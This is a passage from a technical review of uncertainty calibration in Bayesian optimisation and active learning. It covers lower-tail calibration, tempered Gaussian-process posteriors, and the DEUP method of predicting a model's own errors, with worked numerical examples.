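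### Lower-tail calibration

As mentioned earlier, Pion and Vazquez calibrate only the tail of the distribution that EI uses, which is the lower one because they minimise. They ask for two properties below a threshold $t$:

- The average predicted probability of an outcome below $t$ should equal the share of the search space where the function really is below $t$.
- At the inputs where the function is below $t$, the true values should be spread correctly over the part of each predictive distribution below $t$.

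Pion and Vazquez set the threshold at the lowest 5% of the observed values. The incumbent would be the natural choice, but it is the lowest measured value, so there are no data below it to check whether predictions there are calibrated. When the estimated share of the space below the new threshold falls under 1.5%, they keep the old one.

Their method, tcGP, keeps the Gaussian process's mean but replaces each normal distribution with one that has an adjustable tail shape, and multiplies every standard deviation by a common factor. It chooses the shape and factor that bring leave-one-out predictions as close as possible to satisfying the two properties, weighting the clustered queries to resemble evenly spread ones. The calibration target is therefore local, but the correction is the same at every input, so tcGP cannot correct the smooth and rough regions differently.

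The proof that the queries eventually come close to every point assumes that the kernel parameters are fixed and that the common factor stays within limits that keep it from shrinking to zero. The proof does not cover the experiments, which re-estimate the kernel parameters by maximum likelihood at each step.

Correcting the total probability below the threshold seems to matter more than correcting its spread. On the two-dimensional Goldstein–Price function, a version that corrected only the total did about as well as the full method, and better than one that corrected only the spread. On a four-dimensional Ackley function, correcting only the spread slowed the search, and correcting both worked best. All these tests used noiseless measurements. With noise, the function's true values are unknown even at the queried points, so the two properties would have to be redefined.

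Changing the surrogate is another way to get heavier tails. *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* (2026) uses a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian at $q=2$ and has heavier tails for smaller $q$. Its bound on optimisation regret for UCB is larger than the Gaussian one by a factor of order $(\log T)^{1/q-1/2}$, so the extra exploration loosens the guarantee only slowly as $T$ grows.

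### Tempered posteriors

Li and Luo correct the uncertainty by giving each measurement less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a technique called tempering. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the conformal miss rate.) For a Gaussian process, tempering is the same as replacing the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ with $\sigma_n^2/\alpha$.

In the first section's example, a measurement of 1 at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.1 gave a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.29 at $x=0.5$. Tempering with $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the mean to 0.44 and the variance to 0.61. At $x=3$, the variance stays at 1.00, the prior value. Tempering can therefore limit how much measurements reduce the uncertainty near them, but it cannot correct a prior variance that is too small. It has no effect when measurements are noiseless.

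For a fixed $\alpha$, and with EI's standard deviation rescaled as described earlier, the cumulative optimisation regret is with probability at least $1-\delta$ of order

$$\left[B + \sqrt{\alpha\left(\gamma_T + m\log T + \log(1/\delta)\right)}\right]\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_T\,T}{\log(1+\alpha/\sigma_n^2)}}.$$

Here $B$ bounds the function's RKHS norm, $m$ is the number of lengthscales, $\kappa$ depends on the acquisition function, and $\gamma_T$ is the information limit computed with the larger noise variance. The noise part of the bound shrinks as $\alpha$ falls. The part containing $B$ reflects how far tempering pulls the posterior mean towards the prior. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the optimiser ignores its data. In this limit, $\gamma_T$ divided by the logarithm approaches $T/2$, so the part containing $B$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound no longer shows that the search improves.

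The bound supports moderate tempering when noise dominates. It is less informative when the kernel is badly wrong, because it assumes that the function's norm is at most $B$ under every lengthscale the optimiser might choose.

Li and Luo also choose $\alpha$ during the search by comparing the surrogate's stated variances with its prediction errors. Let $V_t$ be the average posterior variance at the queried inputs just before each measurement, and $M_t$ the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The schedule is

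$$\hat\alpha_t = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{V_t + \hat\sigma_n^2}{V_t + M_t}}\right\}.$$

If the model is right, its squared errors average $V_t + \sigma_n^2$, so the schedule tempers even a correct model while $V_t$ is large. With $V_t = 0.29$ and a noise variance of 0.1, $\hat\alpha_t$ would be about 0.76. It approaches 1 if the prediction errors shrink to noise alone, but a lower value if a systematic squared error $b^2$ remains. For example, $\hat\alpha_t$ is 0.5 when $b^2$ is three times the noise variance and $V_t$ is negligible. Li and Luo prove these limits but have no regret bound for a changing $\alpha$.

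Their one-dimensional example uses a wavy function with two equal peaks of height 0.929 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Three runs use PI with a small jitter and start from the same five measurements. By the tenth iteration, the best observed value was 0.968 with $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.819 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.817 without tempering. The 0.968 exceeds the true maximum, so some of it is noise, but only the strongly tempered run had sampled near a peak.

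This is one example, and the online schedule would rarely temper so strongly. It gives 0.1 only if the systematic squared error is at least 99 times the noise variance, which here means errors of about 0.5.

The broader tests used the online schedule on 61 problems with a high noise level. With EI and Gaussian noise, tempering had lower final regret on 39 problems and higher final regret on 17. Tempering won more problems than it lost in nine of the twelve combinations of noise and acquisition function, tied in one and lost more in two. Results were mixed under heavy-tailed noise, where the surrogate's Gaussian noise model is wrong.

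### Does better calibration lead to a better search?

Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*. They ran Gaussian processes, deep ensembles, random forests and two Bayesian neural networks on 128 artificial functions and six problems of tuning a machine learning model. Each search started with ten random measurements, followed by 90 queries.

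The correlation between calibration error and total regret was 0.28 on the artificial functions and 0.42 on the tuning problems. After controlling for surrogate type, it fell to −0.06 and −0.24. The positive correlations came mostly from the Bayesian networks, which were badly calibrated and bad at optimising. On the tuning problems, deep ensembles had over twice the calibration error of Gaussian processes but about 40% less total regret.

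Foldager and colleagues then multiplied every standard deviation by a constant during searches with EI on the tuning problems. All the surrogates were best calibrated with a constant above 1, so they had been overconfident. But regret rose quickly as the constant increased above 1, while constants below 1 did less harm and sometimes helped.

This conflicts with the results for candidates A and B, where overconfidence was the dangerous error. One explanation is that the constant also controls how much the optimiser explores. A large constant pushes EI towards choosing queries by variance alone, which wastes queries in every run, whereas a small one does serious damage only when the predicted mean misses the optimum. There is also no reason to expect correct standard deviations to give the lowest regret over 90 queries, since EI is optimal only for the last query. *Bayesian Optimisation Using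 Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) also finds a benefit from avoiding too much exploration. It combines several Gaussian processes into one surrogate, and calibrating that surrogate improved average performance on 47 functions with all four acquisition functions tested.

Recalibration during the search generally did not help. Foldager and colleagues used the leave-one-out method from Deshpande and Kuleshov's earlier paper. Average total regret rose for all five surrogates, including from 1.60 to 1.84 for Gaussian processes and from 0.95 to 1.15 for deep ensembles. For these two, calibration on independent test inputs also got worse.

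The likely reason is that a short search has too few results to measure calibration. With $N$ independent results, the measured coverage of a perfect model's $p$-quantile has variance $p(1-p)/N$. For a 90% quantile and 20 results, the standard deviation is 6.7 percentage points, so a recalibrator can easily adjust for an error that does not exist. Clustered queries make this worse because they contain less independent information. Deshpande and colleagues' more favourable results come from a different set of functions, with few repetitions of each search.

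### When a greedy rule does better

*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, July 2026) compares four kinds of Gaussian process with eleven neural surrogates in searches that combine many approximate evaluations with a few accurate but resource-intensive ones. Each neural surrogate learns from the approximate data and then learns a correction from the accurate data. The nine test problems range from artificial functions to real chemistry and materials data.

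On every problem, surrogates with smaller calibration errors tended to have higher final regret. The correlation between calibration error and regret ranged from −0.08 to −0.88 and was strongest in a search through 608 porous materials called covalent organic frameworks. The Gaussian processes were the best calibrated but the weakest optimisers on the molecular problems. On the porous materials, the standard Gaussian process ended with a regret of 6.55, against 0.41 for the best neural surrogate. However, the standard Gaussian process had the lowest regret on a smooth two-dimensional function.

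Lee and colleagues also tried a greedy rule, which queries the candidate with the best predicted mean and ignores uncertainty. On the porous materials, it beat all five uncertainty-based rules for ten of the eleven neural surrogates. For one surrogate tested in detail, using uncertainty raised the regret from 0.88 to 6.13. On two other chemistry problems, Thompson sampling beat the greedy rule for all eleven surrogates, while EI and PI were the least reliable. They conclude that the greedy rule is the most robust single default.

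The quality of the predicted mean explains much of this. Switching the standard Gaussian process to the greedy rule barely changed its regret on the porous materials, from 6.60 to 6.71. Its main problem was therefore ranking the candidates wrongly, which better uncertainty alone would not have fixed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a kernel that assumes the same smoothness everywhere suits these molecular descriptions badly. In another comparison, two versions of the neural surrogates had the same calibration error of 0.30 but regrets of 0.39 and 0.58.

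The set-up also favoured greedy search. Quick approximate evaluations had already shown roughly where the good candidates were, which is much of what exploration is for. The optimiser also removed each candidate from a fixed list after querying it, so a greedy search could not keep measuring the same one. Someone who starts with ten measurements and no quick approximation has neither advantage.

The correlations are weak evidence of whether calibrating a given surrogate would make it better or worse. Like Foldager and colleagues' first correlations, they compare different types of model, with no reported control for model type. Lee and colleagues also measured calibration on the low-fidelity evaluations but regret on the high-fidelity ones. The neural surrogates' uncertainty came from a Bayesian linear regression, so its failure on the porous materials may be due more to poor estimates than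 to a general problem with exploring.

Pion and Vazquez's experiments give a fairer test because they compare corrections to the same kind of Gaussian process. Calibrating over the whole search space did not consistently improve on the uncorrected surrogate, and Deshpande and colleagues' online method performed about the same as the uncorrected one on three of four functions. Calibrating the lower tail improved the search on all four. On three of them, a competing method did even better by changing the surrogate's predictions. It did not require the surrogate to fit poor outcomes exactly, which let the surrogate fit good ones more accurately.

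## Predicting the model's error directly

The corrections in the last section rescale or reshape the surrogate's variance. Another approach is to record the surrogate's errors on points outside its training data and train a second model to predict them. Lahlou and colleagues call this Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) and published the final version of their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. The main attraction is that out-of-sample errors include bias, which variance does not measure.

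### Errors on held-out data

DEUP estimates excess risk, which is the expected loss at an input minus the part that no predictor could avoid. The simplest version needs a fixed training set and a separate held-out set:

1. Train the main model on the training set.
2. Calculate its loss on each held-out point.
3. Train an error predictor $e(x)$ on these losses, using squared loss.
4. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the aleatoric uncertainty.

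The result is

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

Training with squared loss makes the error predictor estimate an average, so with enough held-out data $e(x)$ approaches the expected loss at $x$. Losses on the training set would not work, because a flexible model fits its training points closely and its errors there are much smaller than at new points.

The noise estimate $a(x)$ depends on what the learner can measure. Lahlou and colleagues consider three cases:

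- If the outcomes have no noise, $a(x)$ is zero.
- If someone can repeat measurements at the same input, their spread gives an estimate. Two outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ give $\frac{1}{2}(y_1-y_2)^2$, so yields of 70 and 74% give a noise variance of 8. A model fitted to many such estimates predicts the noise at other inputs.
- If neither applies, one can set $a(x)$ to zero anyway. The score then includes the noise, so it overstates epistemic uncertainty. It can still rank candidates if the noise is about the same everywhere.

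Repeating every measurement doubles the number of experiments, and each pair gives only a rough estimate of the noise variance. With normal noise, the standard deviation of that estimate is 1.4 times the true variance. In some laboratories, an instrument's known margin of error could replace the repeats.

### The gap example

Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to data on both sides of a gap, and it was overconfident in the gap. Refitting it with five extra points made it even more confident. DEUP instead leaves the first Gaussian process unchanged, calculates its squared errors on extra held-out points, and learns how those errors depend on the model's variance. The variance in the gap was too small, but it was still larger than the variance near the data, so the error predictor can match the gap's variances to large errors and give high uncertainty across the gap.

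The comparison does not take into account that points used to train the error predictor do not improve the main model, whereas the refitted Gaussian process learned from its five extra points. DEUP better identifies where the main model is wrong, but that model does not improve until the points are added to its training set.

Lahlou and colleagues also tried a noisy version, in which they measured every training point twice to estimate the noise and fitted a straight line to the estimates. The recorded errors were noisy too, so the error predictor needed more held-out data. At some inputs the estimated noise exceeded the predicted error, which made the estimated epistemic uncertainty negative. They suggest clipping such values.

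### Learning from errors during a search

A search can rarely spare results for a held-out set, and its surrogate changes after every query. DEUP gets around the first problem by using each new result twice. The result first tests the surrogate that has not yet seen it, and then it joins the training data. One round has five steps:

1. Fit the main model to all the data so far.
2. Fit the error predictor to all the errors recorded so far.
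3. Give the acquisition function the main model's predictions and the uncertainties $e-a$, and query the candidate with the highest score.
4. Calculate the main model's loss on the new outcome, and record it together with a description of the candidate.
5. Add the outcome to the training data.

The second problem is that recorded errors go out of date, because a large error at an input is a poor guide to the error there once the model has trained on the result. The error predictor's inputs must therefore describe the current data as well as the candidate. Lahlou and colleagues use some or all of four features: the input $x$, the density of the training data around it, a variance from a Gaussian process or an ensemble, and a bit that records whether the point is already in the training set. They call these "stationarizing features" because their relation to the error should stay roughly the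 same as the data grow. For example, an isolated input with a high variance is likely to have a large error in both round 5 and round 50, although different inputs will be isolated by round 50.

In principle, each new result could test every earlier version of the main model, not only the latest. After 50 queries this would give 1,275 recorded errors, but would require storing 50 models. DEUP tests only the latest version, so it records 50 errors.

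DEUP has no recorded errors before the first query, so it creates some by a form of cross-validation. It trains the main model on part of the starting data and records the model's errors on the rest. In the optimisation experiments, Lahlou and colleagues split the starting points into two halves, trained on each half in turn, and then repeated this with a new split. They got four recorded errors for every starting point, so they must have included errors on the training half too. Those errors train the error predictor to give low uncertainty at points the model has already seen. With six starting points, 12 of the 24 errors are out-of-sample, all from models trained on three points.

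### One round in numbers

Suppose a chemist is maximising a yield, the best so far is 81%, and repeated measurements give a noise variance of 4. The error predictor has four recorded errors, in squared percentage points:

| Earlier experiments nearby | Surrogate's standard deviation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 0 | 2.9 | 90 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 118 |

Candidate C has a predicted yield of 80%, a standard deviation of 2 and four experiments nearby. Candidate D has a predicted yield of 74%, a standard deviation of 3 and none nearby. With the surrogate's own standard deviations, EI is 0.40 for C and 0.01 for D, so the chemist would run C.

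If the error predictor averages the two most similar recorded errors, it predicts 8 for C and 104 for D. Subtracting the noise variance of 4 leaves 4 and 100, so the standard deviation is 2 for C, as before, and 10 for D. D's EI rises to 1.43, and the chemist runs D.

Suppose D's yield is 86%. The surrogate predicted 74%, so the chemist records a squared error of 144 next to D's features, "none nearby" and "3", before retraining the surrogate. The predicted squared error for another isolated candidate is now 117, the average of the three recorded for isolated candidates. A candidate close to D has one experiment nearby, so the error predictor has to estimate its error from records with either no experiments nearby or four.

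### From squared error to a standard deviation

That example ended by taking a square root, because EI needs a standard deviation and the error predictor estimates a squared error. It is unclear whether Lahlou and colleagues took this step in their searches. They describe DEUP's output as the standard deviation in EI, but in their appendix on the Ackley functions they describe fitting the Gaussian process's variance to squared errors. They mention a square root only for the drug experiment, which involved no search.

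Without the square root, the score depends on the units. D's excess risk is 100 when yields are in percentage points and 0.01 when they are fractions. Using these values directly as standard deviations would give 100 points and 1 point, respectively, but the correct value is 10 points.

The error predictor in the searches was trained on the logarithm of the squared error, because the errors varied over several orders of magnitude. Averaging logarithms and then exponentiating the result gives less than the ordinary average. If the errors are normal, even a perfect predictor of the average log squared error gives only 28% of the true mean squared error, or 53% of the right standard deviation. Lahlou and colleagues describe no correction for this. The low estimates may not have hurt their results, since Foldager and colleagues found that shrinking every standard deviation did little harm and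 sometimes helped, but they make it hard to call the output calibrated.

Taking the logarithm of the squared error also gives lucky predictions a lot of influence. If typical errors are around 1, errors of 0.001 and 0.1 are both harmless, but their log squared errors differ by 9.2.

### Results in optimisation and control

The first test was a one-dimensional function that Lahlou and colleagues designed to have many local maxima. They ran each method five times, with six initial measurements and 50 queries per run. DEUP with EI found the global maximum within those 50 queries. EI with a Gaussian process often got stuck at a local maximum and did worse than random search. Monte Carlo dropout and a three-network ensemble also did badly.

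In this comparison, DEUP differed from its competitors both in predicting the error directly and in combining two kinds of model. Its main model was a neural network, and its error predictor used $x$ and the variance of a separate Gaussian process. Each competitor used either a network or a Gaussian process for both the prediction and the uncertainty. The experiment didn't include a competitor that combined a network's prediction directly with a Gaussian process's standard deviation, which might have done just as well. With the same set-up, DEUP was also the only method to find the maximum consistently on a two-dimensional test function.

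The Ackley experiments are more informative because they change only the uncertainty estimate. The main model was a Gaussian process, and a second Gaussian process predicted the main model's log squared error from its log variance alone. Lahlou and colleagues ran three searches per method, each starting with 20 noiseless measurements. In ten dimensions, ordinary EI got stuck in local optima, while EI with DEUP reached the global optimum every time.

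They also added DEUP to TuRBO, a method for high-dimensional problems that fits several local Gaussian processes instead of one global one. With 120 evaluations in total, TuRBO with DEUP beat plain TuRBO in every dimension tested, and by a larger margin in higher dimensions.

These results support correcting the variance, but they come from one family of functions with three runs each. Part of ordinary EI's failure may also have been numerical. The experiments predate the common use of LogEI, and a larger standard deviation makes EI less likely to round to zero.

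The last task was CartPole, in which a program learns to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The program, a deep Q-network, estimates the future reward from each action. DEUP predicted the squared error of these estimates, and the program added a multiple of the predicted error to each estimate to encourage exploration. Over five runs, it approached the best possible reward sooner than programs that explored by acting at random, by dropout or by training several networks on resampled data.

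The error predictor's only input here was the log density of the states visited so far. Its bonus therefore depends on how familiar a state is, much like one based on visit counts. The difference is that DEUP learns from errors how large the bonus should be for each action.

### Results in predicting errors

Two further experiments test the uncertainty estimates without choosing any queries. In the first, Lahlou and colleagues predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, using data on 1,385 pairs from one cancer cell line. They trained on 40% of the pairs and tested on 30%, with three repeats. DUE, one of the competing methods, feeds a neural network's features into an approximate Gaussian process.

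| Method | Correlation of uncertainty with error | Share of outcomes in 68% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36.1% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.30 | 10.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 11.4% |
| DUE | 0.12 | 15.2% |

DEUP was clearly the best of the four but still very overconfident. If the errors are normal, 36.1% coverage means its standard deviations were about half as large as they should be, while the ensemble's were about a seventh as large. DEUP's estimates also include the noise, because there were no repeated measurements from which to estimate it and subtract it. Its main network learned from only about 277 training pairs, half of the total, because the other half supplied the out-of-sample errors.

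In the second experiment, Lahlou and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They gave the error predictor examples of unfamiliar images by training five versions of the classifier on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recording their errors on the other two. The calibration that Dale and colleagues tested on materials, by contrast, learned only from familiar compounds.

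On SVHN, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and error was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.378 for DUE. With a larger classifier, DEUP reached 0.465 and the ensemble 0.401. DEUP also had the highest correlation on all 16 types of image corruption in a separate test. But DEUP and the ensemble were equally good at telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images, with both assigning the SVHN image higher uncertainty about 93% of the time.

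Most of DEUP's advantage comes from combining features. The next table gives the rank correlation with error on SVHN for the smaller classifier.

| Inputs to the error predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Density, variance and the seen-or-unseen bit | 0.426 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 |
| Density and the bit | 0.403 |
| Variance and the bit | 0.401 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 |
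| Image alone | 0.352 |

DUE's variance without an error predictor scores 0.378, which is better than an error predictor given only the image. Adding the image to density and variance also worsens the result. The bit helps slightly, although it has the same value for every SVHN image and so cannot rank them. Presumably it helps during training by separating the errors on seen images from those on unseen ones.

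The "error" in this test is unusual. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so the right output is zero for every class, and the loss is

$$-\sum_i \log\left(1-\hat f_i(x)\right),$$

where $\hat f_i(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$. This depends only on the classifier's own outputs. Anyone who already knew that an image was unfamiliar could calculate its loss exactly, without a label or a second model. A correlation of 0.426 is therefore weak evidence that DEUP could predict errors that depend on an unknown outcome, though the drug experiment does test that.

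### What the error predictor can miss

When variance is its only input, as on the Ackley functions, DEUP is a learned form of recalibration that is more flexible than multiplying every standard deviation by the same number. For the straight line fitted to $x^2$, the variance and the error both depend only on the distance from zero. With enough held-out points, an error predictor could therefore learn from the variance alone that the error is zero at $x=0.58$ and large at 0 and 1.

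But the error predictor always gives two candidates with the same variance the same uncertainty. In the earlier example, the correct standard deviations were 0.1 in the smooth region and 0.4 in the rough one. If half of the recorded errors come from each region, the predictor learns an average squared error of 0.085 and gives both candidates a standard deviation of 0.29, so EI still picks the candidate in the smooth region.

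Adding $x$ as an input to the error predictor could help it distinguish the two regions, given enough errors from each. Lahlou and colleagues found that adding $x$ helped on their one-dimensional function, but on the Ackley functions the predictor overfitted and the search got worse. How the error varies with $x$ is probably harder to learn in many dimensions.

The number of recorded errors is a serious limit even with a single feature, because squared errors vary a lot. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of $n$ squared errors has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 20% for 50 errors. If an error predictor has to divide those 50 errors among five kinds of candidate, with ten for each, the relative standard deviation of each average rises to 45%. In the worked example it is 100%, because each group has only two errors, so the standard deviation of 10 estimated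 for D was very unreliable.

The acquisition function also determines which errors the predictor is trained on. EI prefers candidates with a high predicted value, and some of these rank highly only because the surrogate overestimates them. Their errors will tend to be larger than those of ordinary candidates with the same features. An uncertainty estimate that is too low around the optimum is harder to correct, because the search may never sample that region and record an error there. Gaussian processes have the same problem. The cross-validated errors from the starting data are valuable because they do not depend on the acquisition function, but they describe models trained on less data than the current one.

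An error in the noise estimate shifts the estimated excess risk by the same amount, so it matters most where the model is already accurate. Suppose the expected squared error at a candidate is 5 and the noise variance is 4, so the excess risk is 1. Estimating the noise variance as 3 doubles the estimated excess risk, and estimating it as 6 makes it negative. For candidate D, with a predicted squared error of 104, the same mistakes barely change the estimate. DEUP is therefore likely to be more reliable early in active learning, when errors are large, than near the end. If the noise varies between inputs and the learner sets $a(x)$ to zero, DEUP will favour noisy inputs, just as total variance does.

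### Independent tests and uses

Few replications have been published. One benchmark and one application from 2026 use DEUP, but neither involves choosing queries, so the evidence for its optimisation results still comes from the original experiments.

The benchmark in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) is unfavourable to this approach. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known priors with known noise, so they could compute the correct posterior for each training set. Their reference value for epistemic uncertainty is the expected squared gap, under that posterior, between a model's prediction and the true function. This value includes errors from a badly specified model.

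They compared 17 methods on 312 tasks, with ten repeats of each. The average rank correlation with the reference value ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. DEUP and an evidential network were the two worst, whichever kind of prior generated the outcomes. Methods based on Gaussian processes were the best.

However, Wizgall and colleagues tested DEUP in its simplest form. They trained the main network on 80% of the data and the error predictor on the other 20%. The error predictor's only input was $x$, which Lahlou and colleagues' own results suggest is a poor choice. The noise estimate was a single number, the average squared error on the held-out data. Subtracting the same number from every prediction cannot change the ranking, so DEUP ranked inputs by total error, although the noise varied between inputs in three quarters of the tasks.

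A smaller test by Wizgall and colleagues shows what the density feature might have added. They trained each method on white wines and checked whether it gave red wines higher uncertainty than other white wines. DEUP ranked a red wine above a white one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple measure of distance from the training data did so 98% of the time. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances, DEUP fell to 52% and the best method reached only 67%.

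None of the 17 methods accurately predicted the actual squared gap between the model's prediction and the true function. DEUP targets this gap, but its estimates followed the correct posterior variance more closely than the gap itself.

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) uses a model to rank the shares of up to 100 American companies with some connection to AI by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The error predictor estimates how far each company's actual rank will be from its predicted one. Sanderink subtracts an estimate of unavoidable ranking noise from this and sets negative results to zero. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was only about 0.16 to 0.19.

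The predicted uncertainty also tended to rise with the strength of the prediction, with a median rank correlation of 0.62 over 1,865 trading days. Part of this correlation comes from using ranks. If returns were completely random, a company predicted to rank first would finish an average of 50 percentile points from its predicted rank, and one predicted to rank in the middle only 25. Investing less in uncertain companies therefore meant investing less in those with the strongest predictions, and risk-adjusted returns got worse.

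Capping only the positions in the most uncertain 15% worked better. Sanderink reports that this improved risk-adjusted returns from 2024 onwards, although the abstract and introduction give different figures for the size of the improvement. The noise estimate also had to use only information available on the day of each trade. An estimate calculated with hindsight can look harmless on past data but be unusable in practice, and the same would be true in a search.

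### Is there a true uncertainty to learn?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, raise a more basic objection to learning epistemic uncertainty from data. They argue that this uncertainty has no true value to learn, because it depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge as well as on the process that generates the data.

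Their theorems concern networks that output a distribution over possible class probabilities and train on ordinary labels. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the network's distribution should peak near 70% and still give substantial weight to 50%. But if training minimises a convex loss, such as squared or log loss, averaged over probabilities drawn from that distribution, the minimum puts all the weight on 70%. The output then shows no uncertainty after ten tosses, just as it would after ten million.

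The usual fix is to add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that too small a penalty does not remove the false certainty, and too large a penalty keeps the network uncertain however much data it gets. They simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the network's uncertainty on a scale from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance. This uncertainty depended largely on the chosen penalty weight, rising from 0 at a weight of 0.00001 to 7.4 at 0.1 and 9.96 at 10.

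DEUP is not a network of this kind, and Bengs and colleagues mention it only as a different approach. Lahlou and colleagues reply in one sentence that making the error predictor's input depend on the dataset addresses the concern. This answers one complaint, that the loss in these networks does not depend on how much the learner already knows, because density and variance features carry some of that information. But these features are a crude summary of a dataset, and Lahlou and colleagues do not prove that they are enough.

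A stronger reply is that DEUP's target, the excess risk at an input, has a true value once the true function and the noise are fixed, and that held-out losses are evidence about it. The dispute is then whether excess risk should be called epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues think not, because a model with no data near an input can be right there by luck. Its excess risk is then zero, although the learner cannot know that the prediction is right.

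That criticism of the definition is fair, but it applies less to DEUP in practice. The error predictor averages over many points with similar features, so a single lucky prediction among ten bad ones hardly lowers its estimate. It learns something closer to the average error of predictions made in similar circumstances, which is a reasonable definition of uncertainty.

A more practical difficulty is that the learner has to estimate the noise. Suppose a fair coin lands heads in three of four tosses and the model predicts a 75% chance of heads. Its expected squared loss on the next toss is 0.3125, of which 0.25 is noise and 0.0625 is excess risk. To subtract the right amount of noise, the learner needs $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability of heads, and knowing that is almost the same as knowing $p$. If the learner uses the model's own 75% instead, it estimates the noise at 0.1875 and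 the excess risk at 0.125, twice the true value.

In regression, noise often changes slowly across inputs, so repeated measurements at a few inputs can be enough to estimate it at the others. In classification, the noise at an input is determined by the class probabilities there, and predicting it for new inputs is about as hard as the original task. Lahlou and colleagues ignored noise in their image experiment because measuring it would have required studying how often people disagree about the labels.

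## Other error-based rules, and whether a large error marks a useful query

DEUP is one of several methods that use a model's observed errors to choose the next query. They differ in how they define an error and in whether they measure it on outcomes the model has already trained on. Most assume that the best query is the point with the largest error, which is doubtful even when the learner knows the errors exactly.

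### Predicting the loss

Yoo and Kweon's loss-prediction module (2019) is an early version for neural networks. It is a small extra network that takes features from several layers of the main network and predicts the main network's loss on the same input. The two networks train together on the labelled images, and the unlabelled images with the highest predicted losses then go to annotators.

Losses fall as the main network trains, which makes their exact size hard to predict. Yoo and Kweon therefore trained the module to compare pairs of images. If the real losses are 2.0 and 0.5, the module avoids a penalty by predicting a loss for the first image that is higher by at least a fixed margin. Choosing queries requires only a ranking, so this is enough. The method beat random selection at classifying images, detecting objects and estimating people's poses. Its weakness is that, unlike DEUP's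 error predictor, the module learns from losses on images the main network has trained on.

Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study how to estimate a model's expected loss at each input, which they call the conditional risk. It equals the excess risk plus the loss that no predictor could avoid. One of their estimators is a second model trained on observed losses, like DEUP's error predictor. The other works only for classification. It takes class probabilities $p_k(x)$ from another classifier and uses them to average the main classifier's loss over the possible classes:

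$$\hat g(x) = \sum_k \ell(\hat f(x),k)\,p_k(x).$$

Suppose the main classifier gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat and 30% of showing a dog, while the other classifier gives 90% and 10%. Under log loss, the main classifier's estimated error is $-0.9\log 0.7 - 0.1\log 0.3 = 0.44$. If we weighted the losses by the main classifier's own probabilities instead, the estimate would be the entropy of its prediction, 0.61, and choosing queries by it would be ordinary uncertainty sampling.

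In a test on CIFAR-10, the main classifier was a small convolutional network with an average loss of 1.30. With probabilities from EfficientNet, a much stronger classifier, the estimated losses differed from the actual ones by 0.28 on average. With probabilities from a small convolutional network, the difference was 0.96, and training a model to predict the losses gave 1.09 at best. Rescaling EfficientNet's probabilities with a standard calibration method raised the difference from 0.28 to 1.71. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest that the method corrects groups of predictions but distorts individual ones. The best result is of limited use for active learning, because anyone who had the stronger classifier would normally use it as the main model.

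Their main test application is deciding when to hand a case to a human expert. The model should do this when its expected loss on the case exceeds the cost of the expert, so conditional risk is the right quantity for that decision. On eight regression datasets, each with four expert costs, a neural network with a random forest as its error predictor did at least as well as a leading earlier method in 30 of the 32 combinations. They also recommend labelling inputs with high estimated loss, but do not test this.

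### Reusing the training data

Vasilyev and colleagues reserved 40% of their regression data for the error predictor. Someone with thirty measurements can't spare that much, so other methods calculate errors from the model's training data.

Leave-one-out errors are easy to compute for a Gaussian process because the model doesn't need refitting as long as the kernel parameters stay fixed. With $Q = (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}$, the difference between measurement $i$ and its prediction from the others is $[Q\mathbf{y}]_i/Q_{ii}$, and the variance of that prediction is $1/Q_{ii}$.

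These errors belong to inputs that the learner has already queried, so a rule for choosing new inputs has to extend them to the space between. One way is to multiply the posterior variance at a candidate by

$$1 + \frac{(\text{leave-one-out error})^2}{\text{leave-one-out variance}},$$

where both quantities come from the nearest measurement.

In this example, the kernel and noise are those of the first section, and the measurements are 1, −1 and 1 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, and 1, 1 and 1 at $x = 10$, 11 and 12. The posterior variance is the same at 1.4 as at 11.4, because it does not depend on the outcomes. Without the measurement at 1, the model predicts 0.98 there with a variance of 0.50. The measured value of −1 gives a squared error of 3.9, so the rule multiplies the variance at 1.4 by 8.8. At 11, the same prediction differs from the measurement by only 0.02, which gives a factor of 1.0. The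 next query therefore goes near 1, where the function seems to vary faster than the kernel implies. If the −1 was a faulty measurement, however, the rule would still place queries around it.

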